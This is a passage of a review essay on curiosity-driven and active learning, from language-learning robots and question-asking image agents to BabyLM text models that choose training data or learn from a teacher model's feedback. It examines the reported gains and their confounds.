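Children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". If you plot their accuracy against age, the curve is U-shaped. The usual explanation is that a child first memorizes the word, then learns the rule for the past tense and applies it too widely, and finally learns the exception.

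In the third experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. A robot told to "watch magenta pillar" earned its reward for being near the green pole, and a robot told to be near the green pole earned it for watching the magenta pillar. Nine of the ten robots showed a U-shaped curve on these two commands, but none did when the commands had their normal meanings. Midway through training, the network wrongly represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands. By the end of training, in the robot they examined, the command's representation was close to those of the "be near" commands.

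The robots succeeded on the swapped commands 51 per cent of the time on average, but individual success rates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. They succeeded on ordinary untrained commands 74 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent without the swap.

The robots' U-shaped learning curve is strikingly similar to children's, but the experiment had no incurious robots, so it can't show whether curiosity caused the curve. As Tinker and colleagues point out, networks that learned the English past tense from examples had shown the same curve decades earlier, and those networks didn't choose their examples. The curve seems to need only a learner that picks up both rules and exceptions.

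### What the robot chose

The program chose the robot's commands, so a robot that was bad at "push left" couldn't ask for more of it, as a child might ask to play a game again. The robot did choose its movements, which gave it some control over the tutor's sentences, because pushing an object left produced a sentence with "push left" in it. But it could only hear about the two objects in front of it.

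If the tutor named every goal the robot achieved, the robot may also have heard some of the 120 test sentences during training, after doing by accident what they describe. A curious robot would probably have heard more of them. An "untrained" sentence would then be one the robot had never received as a command, though it might have heard it from the tutor. The effect on the results may be limited, since the robot processes commands and the tutor's feedback through separate networks and would still have to connect the two.

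A yoked control could show how useful the curious robots' experience was. Researchers would record everything that happened to a curious robot, including its commands, movements and sensations and the tutor's words. They would then train a second robot, with different starting weights, on this recording, and a third on a recording from an incurious robot. This is feasible because the robots already learn from stored episodes. If the second robot did better than the third, the curious robot had collected better data.

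That still wouldn't isolate the effect on language input, because a curious robot both moves differently and hears different sentences. To isolate it, two yoked robots should receive the same recorded movements and sensations from a curious robot. One would get all of the tutor's sentences, while the other would get only as many as an incurious robot had heard, with the rest removed at random. Any difference in how well they followed new commands would come from the extra language curiosity produced. Neither robot could test its own movements, but any harm from this would affect both equally. The code and many of the trained networks are public, in the dataset *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"*, so another group could run this experiment.

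Tinker and colleagues open their paper by contrasting infants, who learn from little experience, with language models, which need billions of tokens. Their robots do little to close that gap. A robot that receives 60,000 three-word commands hears each of its 17 words more than 10,000 times on average, even if a command repeated throughout an episode counts only once. Tinker and colleagues cite a study in which infants aged 10 to 11 months generalized from four examples, and acknowledge that their robots learn slowly.

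The robot and a language model also learn to do different things. All 180 of the robot's commands have the same form, with no plurals, tenses or changes in word order, and the robot never produces a sentence. A language model learns many thousands of words and the grammar that joins them, but has no arm to move objects with. Tinker and colleagues didn't train a language model on the robot's task, or a robot on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how many tokens of text are equivalent to one episode.

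The researchers compare these robots with a robot arm from their earlier work, which learned two-word commands from supervised examples. After training on 80 per cent of the possible combinations, the arm scored at most 71 per cent on new ones. They take the contrast to mean that curiosity is a more powerful way to learn from limited input. But the robots without curiosity also scored 80.8 per cent after training on only a third of the commands, so something else must explain most of the difference. Jun Tani, the study's senior author, is more cautious about comparisons with children, and says in the press release that "the robots are not thinking like children".

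### Goals imagined in words

An older system gave the agent more control over what it practiced. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that explores simulated scenes with a partner who describes what it has done after an episode but never gives it commands or rewards. The agent keeps these descriptions as possible goals and learns a reward function that determines whether a sentence is true of what has happened. It can then choose a goal and use the function to score its own attempts.

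The agent also makes up goals by recombining sentences it knows. If it has heard "push the red cup" and "lift the blue cup", it can set itself the goal "lift the red cup" before anyone has mentioned it. This is closer to a self-generated curriculum than the commands of Tinker's robot. It also addresses a weakness of hindsight relabelling, which can only make goals from outcomes the agent has already reached.

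Recombining words can also produce goals that make no sense, such as "pour the drawer". Because the agent judges its own success, it might reward itself for something that doesn't match the sentence, much as a language model that votes on its own answers can confirm a mistake. A partner who keeps describing what really happened lets the agent correct its judgement.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a paper on agents that set their own goals, notes that IMAGINE learned only simplified sentences built on fixed patterns and so can't be considered proficient in language. IMAGINE's 2025 successor, MAGELLAN, predicts its own progress on goals from their wording. It starts from a language model that can already handle far more language than IMAGINE could, but it picks its goals from a list instead of inventing them.

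### Asking about pictures

Tinker and colleagues would like future robots to ask for guidance or clarification. Researchers had already tried this with images. *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017) trained an agent on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple colored shapes. Most systems that answer questions about pictures learn from a fixed set of questions that people have written. This agent saw only the picture and had to decide what to ask:

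1. One module proposes a set of questions about the picture.
2. A second module tries to answer questions, and its state indicates what the agent still doesn't know.
3. A third module uses both to pick a single question.
4. An oracle, a program with a full description of the scene, answers it.
5. All three modules train on the picture, the question and the answer.

*Ask Before You Act* (2022), which builds on this work, reports that the agent was more sample-efficient and better at handling a mix of test questions that differed from the mix in training. Here, one unit of experience is a question and its answer.

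The agent's questions were short computer programs, because the oracle couldn't process English. Nobody told the agent the rules for writing them. If it asked an invalid question, the oracle reported that the question was invalid and whether all the objects mentioned were in the picture. In effect, every question was also a membership query about the oracle's language.

*Visual Curiosity* (2018) gave the agent question templates, so it had little to learn about how to form a question. The agent chose which property and which object to ask about and, if necessary, a second object to identify the first. The oracle could answer, or reply that the question was invalid or ambiguous. "What is the color of the sphere?" is invalid if there is no sphere and ambiguous if there are two. To get an answer when there are two, the agent has to ask about, say, the sphere next to the cube. This teaches it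 how much to say so that a listener knows which object it means. The agent kept a memory of what it had asked and earned rewards for questions that brought in new knowledge.

*Ask Before You Act* extended the idea from still pictures to agents that act. Its agent is trained to ask informative and relevant questions about its surroundings. In all of these systems, the oracle always answers correctly, however many questions the agent asks.

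### Questions that a model can't learn from

Letting a model choose its training examples has worked much less well with real photographs and questions written by people. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied active learning for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" The model chose which questions from a pool to get answers for. In older tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, active learning had cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten. In visual question answering, a wide variety of active learning methods failed to beat random selection across five models and four datasets.

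Karamcheti and colleagues examined the individual examples that eight methods chose and found that the methods kept choosing questions the models couldn't learn to answer. Some asked about writing in the photograph, which the models couldn't read, and others required outside knowledge. The researchers call these questions "collective outliers" because they form whole categories of difficult examples rather than isolated cases.

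Suppose a pool contains 10,000 questions, of which 2,000 are of this kind, and there is money for 1,000 answers. Random selection uses about 800 of those answers on the other questions, which the model can learn from. A method that selects questions by uncertainty keeps choosing from the 2,000, because the model is unsure about nearly all of them and stays unsure after seeing more answers. If 900 of the 1,000 answers go to these questions, only 100 are left for the ones the model can learn from, an eighth as many as with random selection.

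This is a form of the noisy TV problem, except that static is unpredictable for every learner, while the writing on a shop sign is clear to a model that can read. Whether an example is worth choosing therefore depends on the learner as well as the example. Asking several annotators the same question wouldn't help, because the difficulty doesn't come from their answers.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed outliers from the pool, active learning became much more sample-efficient. This confirms their explanation, but outliers are hard to remove when the questions are unlabeled. Finding out that a model can't learn from a question normally requires the question's answer and some training, which active learning is supposed to avoid. Learning progress would be a better guide than uncertainty if the model could measure it for groups of similar questions, since progress on questions about signs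 would stay near zero. But the model would first need answers to some questions in each group.

The outliers also help explain why asking questions worked on CLEVR. Its questions concern only things like shape, color and position, and the oracle can answer every valid one from the scene itself. None requires reading a shop sign or knowing a fact about history. An agent can therefore ask about whatever it finds most uncertain with little risk of wasting its questions, which is seldom true with photographs or ordinary conversation.

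## Text models that choose which sentences to train on

Choosing which sentences to train on may let a text model learn from fewer words, if some sentences teach it more than others, or with less computation. It doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, as it can for a model that requests labels for photographs, because the text itself supplies each next word. Much of the evidence on learning from fewer words comes from the BabyLM Challenge, where entrants in each track work under the same limits.

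### Word limits and exposure limits

The 2026 competition has three tracks, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the organisers' call for papers. Strict-Small allows a corpus of 10 million words. Strict and the new Multilingual track each allow 100 million, which Multilingual entrants can divide between English, Dutch and Chinese as they like. The organisers supply an English corpus for the Strict track, with about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million of other dialogue.

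Entrants can replace any of this text with their own. Bazin and colleagues note that the 2024 winner took a third of its training text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and another third from a collection called Cosmopedia. The limit applies only to the words a model trains on, not to the much larger collections an entrant may have picked them from.

In 2023 the organisers did not limit repetition, and the winning Strict-Small model went through its 10 million words more than 2,000 times. Since 2025 they have limited total exposure, including repeated readings, to 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks. Entrants must also save copies of the model during training, at first after every million words, so the organisers can compare how fast models learn.

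A model that chooses its own training text can train on some passages twenty times and skip others, or take them in a different order. It can't train on more text in total than a model that goes through the whole corpus ten times.

### What the tests measure

Most of the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to different sentences, so the model doesn't have to follow instructions. For example, it passes an item in BLiMP, the main grammar test, if it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table".

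| Test | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 50% |
| BLiMP supplement | The same, mainly for questions and dialogue | 50% |
| EWoK | Prefer the text that fits everyday knowledge of the world | 50% |
| Entity tracking | Pick the contents of a box from five options, after a list of moves | 20% |
| GLUE | Classify short texts, after extra training on each of seven tasks | Differs by task |

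The organisers also measure how closely a model resembles people, for instance whether the words it finds surprising are the ones people read slowly.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten of the leading public Strict-Small entries as of 8 September 2026. They scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP, well above chance, but only between 17 and 29 per cent on entity tracking, where some did worse than guessing. A method that improves the average may have improved only one of these abilities.

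### The record of curricula

In the first competition, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, the most popular approach. Warstadt and colleagues report that these teams sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or surprisal, moved from easy sources to hard ones, or enlarged the vocabulary in stages. Most found no consistent improvement. One team compared many kinds of curriculum under careful controls, found that none helped across the tests, and won an award for its negative result.

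Most of these curricula were fixed schedules for passive learners. They show that human judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model should read first, but leave open whether the model's own state would be a better one.

Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, and other methods again did better. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, attribute the best results to new architectures, training objectives and training procedures. But one training objective, AMLM, which won the Strict-Small award for language tasks, gave the model a kind of choice over which words it practiced, though not over which sentences it read. Many BabyLM models learn by filling in words that the training program has hidden. With AMLM, the program hid words more often if the model still predicted them poorly.

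Bazin and colleagues describe this as a sort of model-driven curriculum, while Charpentier and colleagues class it as a training objective. If it counts as a curriculum, the results for curricula look a little better. AMLM scored 58.3 on language tasks, compared with 57.3 for the best of the organisers' own models. But the two models differed in more than how they chose words to hide, so we can't tell how much of the one-point lead came from that choice.

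Papers from the 2026 round give mixed results for fixed orders. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compares two ways of using the same 100 million tokens, of which 60 per cent were Dutch and the rest English and Chinese. One model trained on all the text shuffled together, and another trained on 40 million tokens of Dutch before equal amounts of all three languages. The shuffled version did better than any other model in the study. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the model trained first on single lines as separate texts and later on whole documents. This raised its score on the BLiMP supplement by 8.5 points but slightly lowered its BLiMP score.

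### Choosing passages by their pattern of surprise

Active Curriculum Language Modeling, or ACLM, is a more direct attempt to let a text model choose what it reads. Xudong Hong, Sharid Loáiciga and Asad Sayeed entered the first version in 2023 and finished in the middle of the field. That version calculated surprisal once, with a simple model of three-word sequences, so its view of what was surprising never changed. Hong, Loáiciga and Sayeed (2024), in *A surprisal oracle for when every layer counts*, instead used the model that was learning. The program cuts the corpus into passages of 128 tokens and then works as follows:

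1. Train a new model on a random subset of the passages. The rest form the pool.
2. Have the model calculate the surprisal of every token in every pool passage. Each passage becomes a list of 128 numbers.
3. Among the passages the model has already trained on, find the one it still finds most surprising.
4. Find the pool passages whose lists of surprisals are most similar to that one's, and move them from the pool to the training set.
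5. Train again, recalculate the surprisals and go back to step 3.

This procedure doesn't simply choose the hardest text. In the invented example below, each passage has only four tokens, and the passage that still has the highest surprisal under the model has token surprisals of 2, 9, 3 and 8 bits. Distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

| Pool passage | Surprisals | Average | Distance |
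|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 3, 9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| B | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

The program picks passage A. Passage C is much more surprising on average, but its pattern is different. Hong and colleagues propose that the learner looks for more cases that surprise it in the same way. A child confused by one question with an unusual word order might benefit from hearing several more like it.

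A list of surprisals is a crude description of which parts of a passage the model predicts poorly. If the original passage began one token later, its surprisals might be 9, 3, 8 and 2. The distance from the original list would then be 12.1, so the shifted passage would be rated less similar to the original than passage C is, although it would share most of the original's words. The program cuts passages every 128 tokens without regard to sentence boundaries, so such shifts are common. Two passages can also have similar lists for unrelated reasons, such as a rare name in one and a difficult verb in the other.

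Noise can also distort the choice of starting point. A passage that still has high surprisal after training may contain a new grammatical pattern, but it may also be a list of names or a badly transcribed conversation. ACLM measures how high the surprisal is but not whether it is falling, so it could select more unpredictable text, much as an agent can keep watching a noisy TV.

### Large gains on one test in 2024

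Hong and colleagues tested ACLM on ELC-BERT, the architecture that won in 2023. They couldn't use batches as large as the winner's, so they trained their own versions of ELC-BERT on smaller ones, with and without ACLM. They also tried compressing each list of 128 surprisals to 64, 32 or 7 numbers. The table gives the range across the two versions without ACLM and the four with it, along with one of the organisers' models for comparison.

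| Model | BLiMP | EWoK | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' model (LTG-BERT) | 60.6 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| ELC-BERT without ACLM | 47.9–49.1 | 64.9–65.2 | 61.0–63.4 |
| ELC-BERT with ACLM | 50.7–51.8 | 69.8–72.1 | 63.5–65.7 |

On EWoK, the test of world knowledge, the best ACLM model scored 72.1 and the better of the two models without ACLM scored 65.2. All four ACLM models beat both models without it on all three tests. Hong and colleagues speculate that ACLM may put text in an order that suits the way some tasks build on others.

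On BLiMP, however, all six models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had learned almost none of the grammar it tests. A model that couldn't tell "the keys are" from "the keys is" would be unlikely to know much about how the world works. Even the models without ACLM scored about 15 points above the organisers' models on EWoK, so most of the lead appeared without any sentence selection. Together, these results suggest that something in the training setup or the scoring raised the EWoK results. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully analyze whether the differences were statistically significant.

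### No consistent gain with matched settings in 2025

The gain in world knowledge did not reappear the following year. *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method* (Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed, 2025) applied ACLM to GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. Every version, with or without ACLM, scored between 49.4 and 50.2 per cent on EWoK, about what guessing would give.

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Fysikoudi and colleagues mixed these two objectives in three ratios. For each ratio, they trained one model with ACLM and one without it, using the same vocabulary, batch size and passage length. These three pairs are the best-controlled comparisons in the study.

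| Ratio of objectives | GLUE, with ACLM | GLUE, without | BLiMP, with ACLM | BLiMP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 52.8 | 54.2 |
| 1:3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| 1:7 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 54.2 | 54.8 |

ACLM lowered the BLiMP score in all three pairs. It lowered the GLUE score in one pair and raised it in the other two, with an average difference of less than 0.2 points. The GLUE differences are too small to interpret. On one of the seven GLUE tasks, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the models' scores differ in steps of about 1.9 points, as they would on a test with 52 questions. One more correct answer on that task would raise the GLUE average by almost 0.3 points, nearly half of the gap in the first row.

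The highest GLUE score in the study was 62.5, from a model trained with ACLM. That model also had a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens instead of 8,192 and a batch size of 64 instead of 256. Fysikoudi and colleagues found that smaller vocabularies and batches tended to do better, but they didn't train a model with those settings and no ACLM. The 0.4-point lead over the best model without ACLM could therefore come entirely from the vocabulary and batch size.

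They also reversed the rule, so the program looked for passages similar to the one the model found *least* surprising. If the original rule found the most useful text, the reversed rule should have done clearly worse. It did in 2023, when it delayed learning a good deal. In 2025 it lowered GLUE scores by 1.3 points in one comparison and 0.3 in another, but models trained with it had the study's highest scores on BLiMP (57.3) and entity tracking (40.9).

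Entity tracking scores were very unstable. One ACLM model scored 41.8 per cent after 20 million tokens and 13.4 per cent at the end of training, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A model can score below chance because some wrong options repeat what a box used to contain or the result of the latest move, and a model that has learned to repeat recent text may choose them over the right answer.

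Entity tracking scores also vary for reasons unrelated to choosing data. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), four models trained on the same 10-million-word BabyLM corpus scored from 14 to 27 per cent on entity tracking, but all scored between 50 and 51 on EWoK. Two of them had the same architecture, but only one also learned from other models' predictions, and their entity tracking scores were 11 points apart. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both tests as supplementary because they appear noisier than BLiMP.

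The 2025 experiment may not have been a fair test of ACLM. The organisers' report lists an ACLM model at 50.3 on language tasks, seven points below the best GPT-BERT models that the organisers trained under the same word limits. Fysikoudi and colleagues had only two graphics processors, kept passages to 128 tokens in most runs and had to change how the data reached the processors. They list 149 training steps for their best model, while the organisers' version took 9,914. After so little training, the model may not have learned enough grammar for its selection of passages to be useful.

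### Ordering documents by influence

A surprising document may be useful or just noise. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) uses a score meant to distinguish the two, which estimates whether training on one document would help the model predict the others.

The score uses gradients. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that determines how the training program would adjust the weights to lower the loss on that document. If two documents have gradients that point in the same direction, training on one should also improve predictions on the other. If the gradients point in opposite directions, training on one should make predictions on the other worse. Schoenegger and colleagues calculate

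influence(z) = average of cos(g(z), g(z′)) over all documents z′

Here g(z) is the gradient of document z. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. To reduce computation, the method uses only the gradients for the weights that represent the input tokens.

Suppose a corpus has three documents and the model has two weights. The gradients are (1, 0) for a story, (0.8, 0.6) for a conversation and (0, 1) for a recipe. The cosine is 0.8 between the story and the conversation, 0.6 between the conversation and the recipe, and 0 between the story and the recipe. Including each document's cosine of 1 with itself, the averages are 0.6 for the story, 0.8 for the conversation and 0.53 for the recipe. The conversation has the most influence because it has something in common with both others. A page of random phone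 numbers would have little influence, however surprising it was, because learning it would not help the model predict anything else.

To build the curriculum, Schoenegger and colleagues first train a surrogate model on the corpus in random order for ten passes, saving a copy after each pass. They then use each copy to score every document. Finally, they train a new model from scratch for ten passes, sorting the documents in each pass by the scores from the matching copy. The new model is a passive learner because its curriculum comes from another model's scores at the same stage of training, much as a yoked child gets the words that another child asked for.

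The researchers trained 84 models, one for each combination of two architectures, three corpora and 14 orders of the training text. Ten of the orders used influence scores, one was random, and the other three followed human ideas of difficulty. The largest gains over random order were 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words, and 4.6 points for Llama, which predicts the next word. These are averages across BLiMP, EWoK, GLUE, entity tracking and other tests.

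RoBERTa's gain looks large partly because it scored so low when trained in random order. On the standard BabyLM corpus, it averaged 46.6 per cent in random order, compared with 54.1 for Llama. Of the 39 RoBERTa models trained in a non-random order, only two scored lower than those trained in random order, and by less than a point. On the standard corpus, RoBERTa gained 11.8 points from a handcrafted order that ran from child-directed speech through dialogue to books and needed no surrogate or gradients.

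Llama is the harder test because its random baseline was stronger. One of the influence orders gained 1.3, 3.0 and 0.4 points on the three corpora. Others lost between 3 and 5 points. Because there was only one model per combination, the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

Schoenegger and colleagues also found that sorting from low to high influence was not consistently better or worse than sorting from high to low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a curriculum, in which a learner needs to learn some things before others. They suggest that the benefit may come from grouping, because sorting in either direction puts similar documents in the same batch. Researchers could test this by keeping the same batches but shuffling their order. If the gain remained, the order of the batches would not be its cause.

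Some of the orders moved steadily from one end of the influence scale to the other over the whole of training, without returning to earlier documents. These did worse than orders that covered the whole corpus in every pass. The orders that worked are less like a child's experience, because children don't hear all the speech of their childhood ten times.

The score also favors the most common kind of document, so a learner that used it to choose its own training text would tend to pick more of what it already had most of. Speech to children made up 28 per cent of the words in the standard corpus but 54 per cent of the documents, because its documents are short. When Schoenegger and colleagues discarded the less influential half of the documents in each pass, more than 90 per cent of what remained was speech to children.

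The final model stays within the limit of 100 million words, but the whole method uses about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Training the surrogate takes ten passes through the corpus, and scoring takes roughly the equivalent of another ten, because calculating a gradient for a text takes about as much work as training on it. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that they could save some of this computation by reusing the gradients from the surrogate's training.

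### A large training run

Extra computation matters less if the selection makes a much longer training run more efficient. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Should Data Teach?*, training a model of about 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a thousand times the exposure limit in Strict-Small.

Chen and colleagues began with a skill that language models need early in training. If "dax 7" appears in a text and "dax" appears again later, a model should be able to predict "7". To do this, the network has to link each token to the one before it, find the earlier "dax" that matches the current one, and copy the "7" that followed it. Chen and colleagues identified the parts of the network that do the matching, and ranked training examples by how much they would help those parts develop. They used the selected examples for the first 1.2 billion tokens of training and sampled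 the rest in the ordinary way. The total collection of text was the same as in an ordinary run.

The model that started on selected data needed 82 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score on unseen text, and it was still ahead after 100 billion. Reordering about 1 per cent of the data therefore reduced the tokens needed by 18 per cent. The difference in loss is smaller because the loss curve is nearly flat by this point. If the exponent β is 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, an ordinary model's excess loss is only about 6 per cent higher at 82 billion tokens than at 100 billion.

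Chen and colleagues also compared examples ranked by a model that was still developing the matching skill with examples ranked by a model that had finished developing it. Training on the developing model's rankings worked better, with perplexity 2.6 per cent lower after 1.2 billion tokens. This is better evidence than anything from BabyLM that the usefulness of an example depends on what the learner can already do.

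However, the large model didn't choose its own training text. The researchers decided which skill to develop, used a pilot run to decide when to stop the special examples, and fixed that schedule before the main run. The result therefore supports basing curricula on a model's internal state, but it doesn't show that the learner has to make the choices during its own training.

The 18 per cent figure counts only the tokens in the main run. Whether the method also saves computation depends on how many candidates it has to score. In the units used for the invented grammar test, training on a token takes three units and calculating its surprisal takes one, so avoiding 18 billion tokens of training saves 54 billion units. The table shows how large a pool of candidates the method could score with those units, ignoring the pilot run.

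| How each candidate gets its score | Units per token | Largest pool before the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from a full-size model | 3 | 18 billion tokens |
| Surprisal from a full-size model | 1 | 54 billion tokens |
| Surprisal from a model a tenth of the size | 0.1 | 540 billion tokens |

Scoring by gradients would be worth the compute if the pool were less than 15 times the size of the selected text. A small scoring model could search a much larger pool, but the sentences most useful to it may not be the most useful to the model being trained. Repeated selection also takes more compute. ACLM scores its pool again in every round, and a learner that did this ten times on the same compute budget could search a pool only a tenth as large. Engineers can also reuse a fixed selection to train later models, which is harder with a selection that follows one learner's progress.

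### Limits of a fixed pool

In the experiment by ter Hoeve and colleagues, ten well-chosen sentences were far better than ten random ones because half of the pool was useless for the exam. People have already made a similar selection for the BabyLM corpora, choosing speech to children, stories and simple encyclopedia articles because they expected a young learner to benefit from them. If most of the remaining passages are about equally useful, even perfect selection can't be much better than random selection. Web text varies more in quality, so selection could help more there.

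A model that chooses its training sentences is also limited to the sentences in its corpus. A word that occurs once in a million words will appear about ten times in a 10-million-word corpus. If the model's predictions for that word are uncertain, it can train on those ten sentences earlier or more often, but it can't get an eleventh. A child who is unsure what a chisel is can ask, and hear a new sentence about it.

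Filtering training text can leave gaps that are hard to fill later. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large collection of web pages down to what American children learn by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. They compared models trained on the resulting 88 billion tokens with models trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Using larger models, training further on maths problems and adding examples to the prompt all improved performance on material within the curriculum but did little for material beyond it. The researchers chose this filter, but a model that kept choosing easy text would end up with similar gaps.

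Rearranging a corpus also can't supply corrections, because every sentence in it is, apart from errors, a positive example of the language. If a model gives "goed" a fairly high probability, it can select sentences with "went" until it learns to predict "went" in those contexts. But it can't make a membership query, such as submitting "she goed home" to find out whether anyone would accept it. The absence of "goed" from 10 million words is useful evidence, but a passive model trained on the whole corpus gets the same evidence.

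Two leading entries from 2026 changed the text instead of only choosing among existing sentences. An automated research system at Zhejiang University produced the Strict-Small model that topped the September leaderboard, and the model's development included training on compact restatements of passages. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the Multilingual track when the paper was submitted. Edman and Fraser, who had won in 2025 with AMLM's adaptive choice of hidden words, this time had a large language model summarize the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger model and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score by 11 points.

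The learner didn't request the new text in either case, so these results don't show whether it would have requested the right text. They also depend on a second model that was already trained on the language. The BabyLM rules count the words this model writes for the learner, but not the text it was trained on.

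## Text models that learn from a teacher's response to what they write

A teacher model can respond to what a particular student model writes. If the student continues "yesterday she" with "goed home", the teacher can correct the sentence, write its own version or score the attempt. The student then trains on that response, so its writing affects what it trains on next. By contrast, the large model behind Edman and Fraser's Multilingual entry would have written the same summaries and translations for any student.

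A student model that gets a teacher's response to its writing can find out that a sentence is wrong, unlike one that chooses from a fixed corpus. The feedback also changes as the student improves. If it often writes "goed", it gets many corrections, which stop once it writes "went". But it gets no feedback on anything it never attempts, such as long questions.

A learner can get feedback on its writing without seeking information. A toddler who points at a fox and says "dog?" is testing a guess, whereas a language model writes whatever words it gives a high probability, whether or not a reply would teach it anything. In their plan for interactive language modeling, ter Hoeve and colleagues distinguish a student that simply generates text from one that experiments with its writing to elicit feedback. Most later experiments use students that simply generate text.

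### Corrections and scores

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added an interaction track, in which a student could learn from a larger model. Under the rules described by Charpentier and colleagues, the student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own. The teacher had to be one of three Llama models or a language model with fewer than a billion weights. The student couldn't access the teacher's weights or its probabilities for each word.

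The organisers' own model, which served as the baseline, learned from corrections:

1. The student gets the first 256 tokens of a passage from the corpus and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, revises the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant.
3. The student trains on the passage with the revised ending, by ordinary next-word prediction.
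4. The student then trains on pairs of endings, which makes the teacher's version more probable relative to its own. The method for this step is called SimPO.

The program repeated this for 20 rounds, using a different twentieth of the corpus each time.

A score gives the student much less information than a correction or ordinary text, either of which supplies a suitable word at every position. If a teacher gives a 60-word story 4 points out of 9, the score doesn't show which words lost the other five points. Reinforcement learning makes the whole story more or less probable, and the effect of each word emerges only over many stories.

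### Trials and demonstrations

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, tested whether a teacher could speed up word learning from the start of training. The student was a GPT-2 model with random weights, and the teacher was a model of the same architecture that had already trained in the ordinary way for 100,000 steps. After every three steps of next-word prediction, the student took one interactive step. It received the first five tokens of a sentence and wrote the rest (the "trial"), and the teacher completed the same five tokens (the "demonstration"). The student then trained on both texts by reinforcement learning.

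The reward depends on how advanced a text is for the student's stage of training:

r = log(n̂ / n)

Here n is the student's current training step and n̂ is the step at which a model typically writes text like this. To estimate n̂, Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 2.5 million text samples that the teacher had produced at different stages of its training. With base-10 logarithms, a student that writes text typical of step 5,000 earns a reward of 1 at step 500 and −1 at step 50,000.

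Their measure of word learning, the neural age of acquisition, is based on a word's average surprisal in test sentences. As the model learns the word, its surprisal falls from a maximum to a minimum. The "age" is the training step at which surprisal has fallen by a given share of that distance, such as half. The table covers words from a standard checklist of young children's vocabulary and converts the published results from logarithms into training steps. The "stricter" figures average the results for ten thresholds, from 50 to 95 per cent of the fall.

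| Training | BabyLM corpus, half | BabyLM corpus, stricter | Books, half | Books, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 850 | 1,550 | 1,000 | 1,820 |
| With trials | 720 | 1,480 | 1,120 | 2,000 |
| With demonstrations | 300 | 1,200 | 460 | 930 |
| With both | 130 | 740 | 290 | 1,290 |

Trials alone made little difference, probably because an untrained student writes almost nothing worth rewarding. Demonstrations alone helped a lot, and adding trials usually helped further. The exception is the stricter measure on books, where demonstrations did better without trials. For a second list of common words, the student given both learned fastest on either corpus. The extra text doesn't explain the gain, because when Ma and colleagues trained a student on the same kinds of text by next-word prediction instead of reinforcement learning, it learned about as fast as the ordinary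 model.

Ma and colleagues call this corrective feedback, but in its demonstrations the teacher completes the same five tokens whatever the student has written. Only the trials make the student an active learner, so the relevant comparison is between the last two rows.

The teacher's choice of words did matter. When the program kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, students learned those words more slowly, but eventually picked them up from the corpus and their own trials. The researchers also report that practice helps, because surprisal for verbs and function words fell as the student used them more. This evidence is weaker because cumulative use can only rise during training and surprisal mostly falls, so the two would be correlated even if practice did nothing.

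The head start was gone by the end of the 10,000 steps, when students with a teacher knew about as many words as those without one. On later language tasks, students with a teacher averaged 67.5 and those without averaged 67.2. Each interactive step also took about nine times as much GPU time as an ordinary one. A student's 10,000 interactive steps took 72 GPU hours, while the teacher's 100,000 ordinary steps took 80.

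### Stories graded by a language model

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, used scores alone and won the interaction track. Their student, another GPT-2 model, first trained on 90 million words of the BabyLM corpus. It then continued the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times. Llama 3.1 gave each story between 0 and 3 points for readability, for coherence and for creativity. The reward was

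R = (1/1.4) · [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 · L/100] + r_KL

The three scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃, and L is the story's length in words. The last term lowers the reward if the student drifts too far from its earlier version. A story with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a length of 82 words gets a reward of 0.71 before that term. One more point from the teacher or 28 more words would each add about 0.08.

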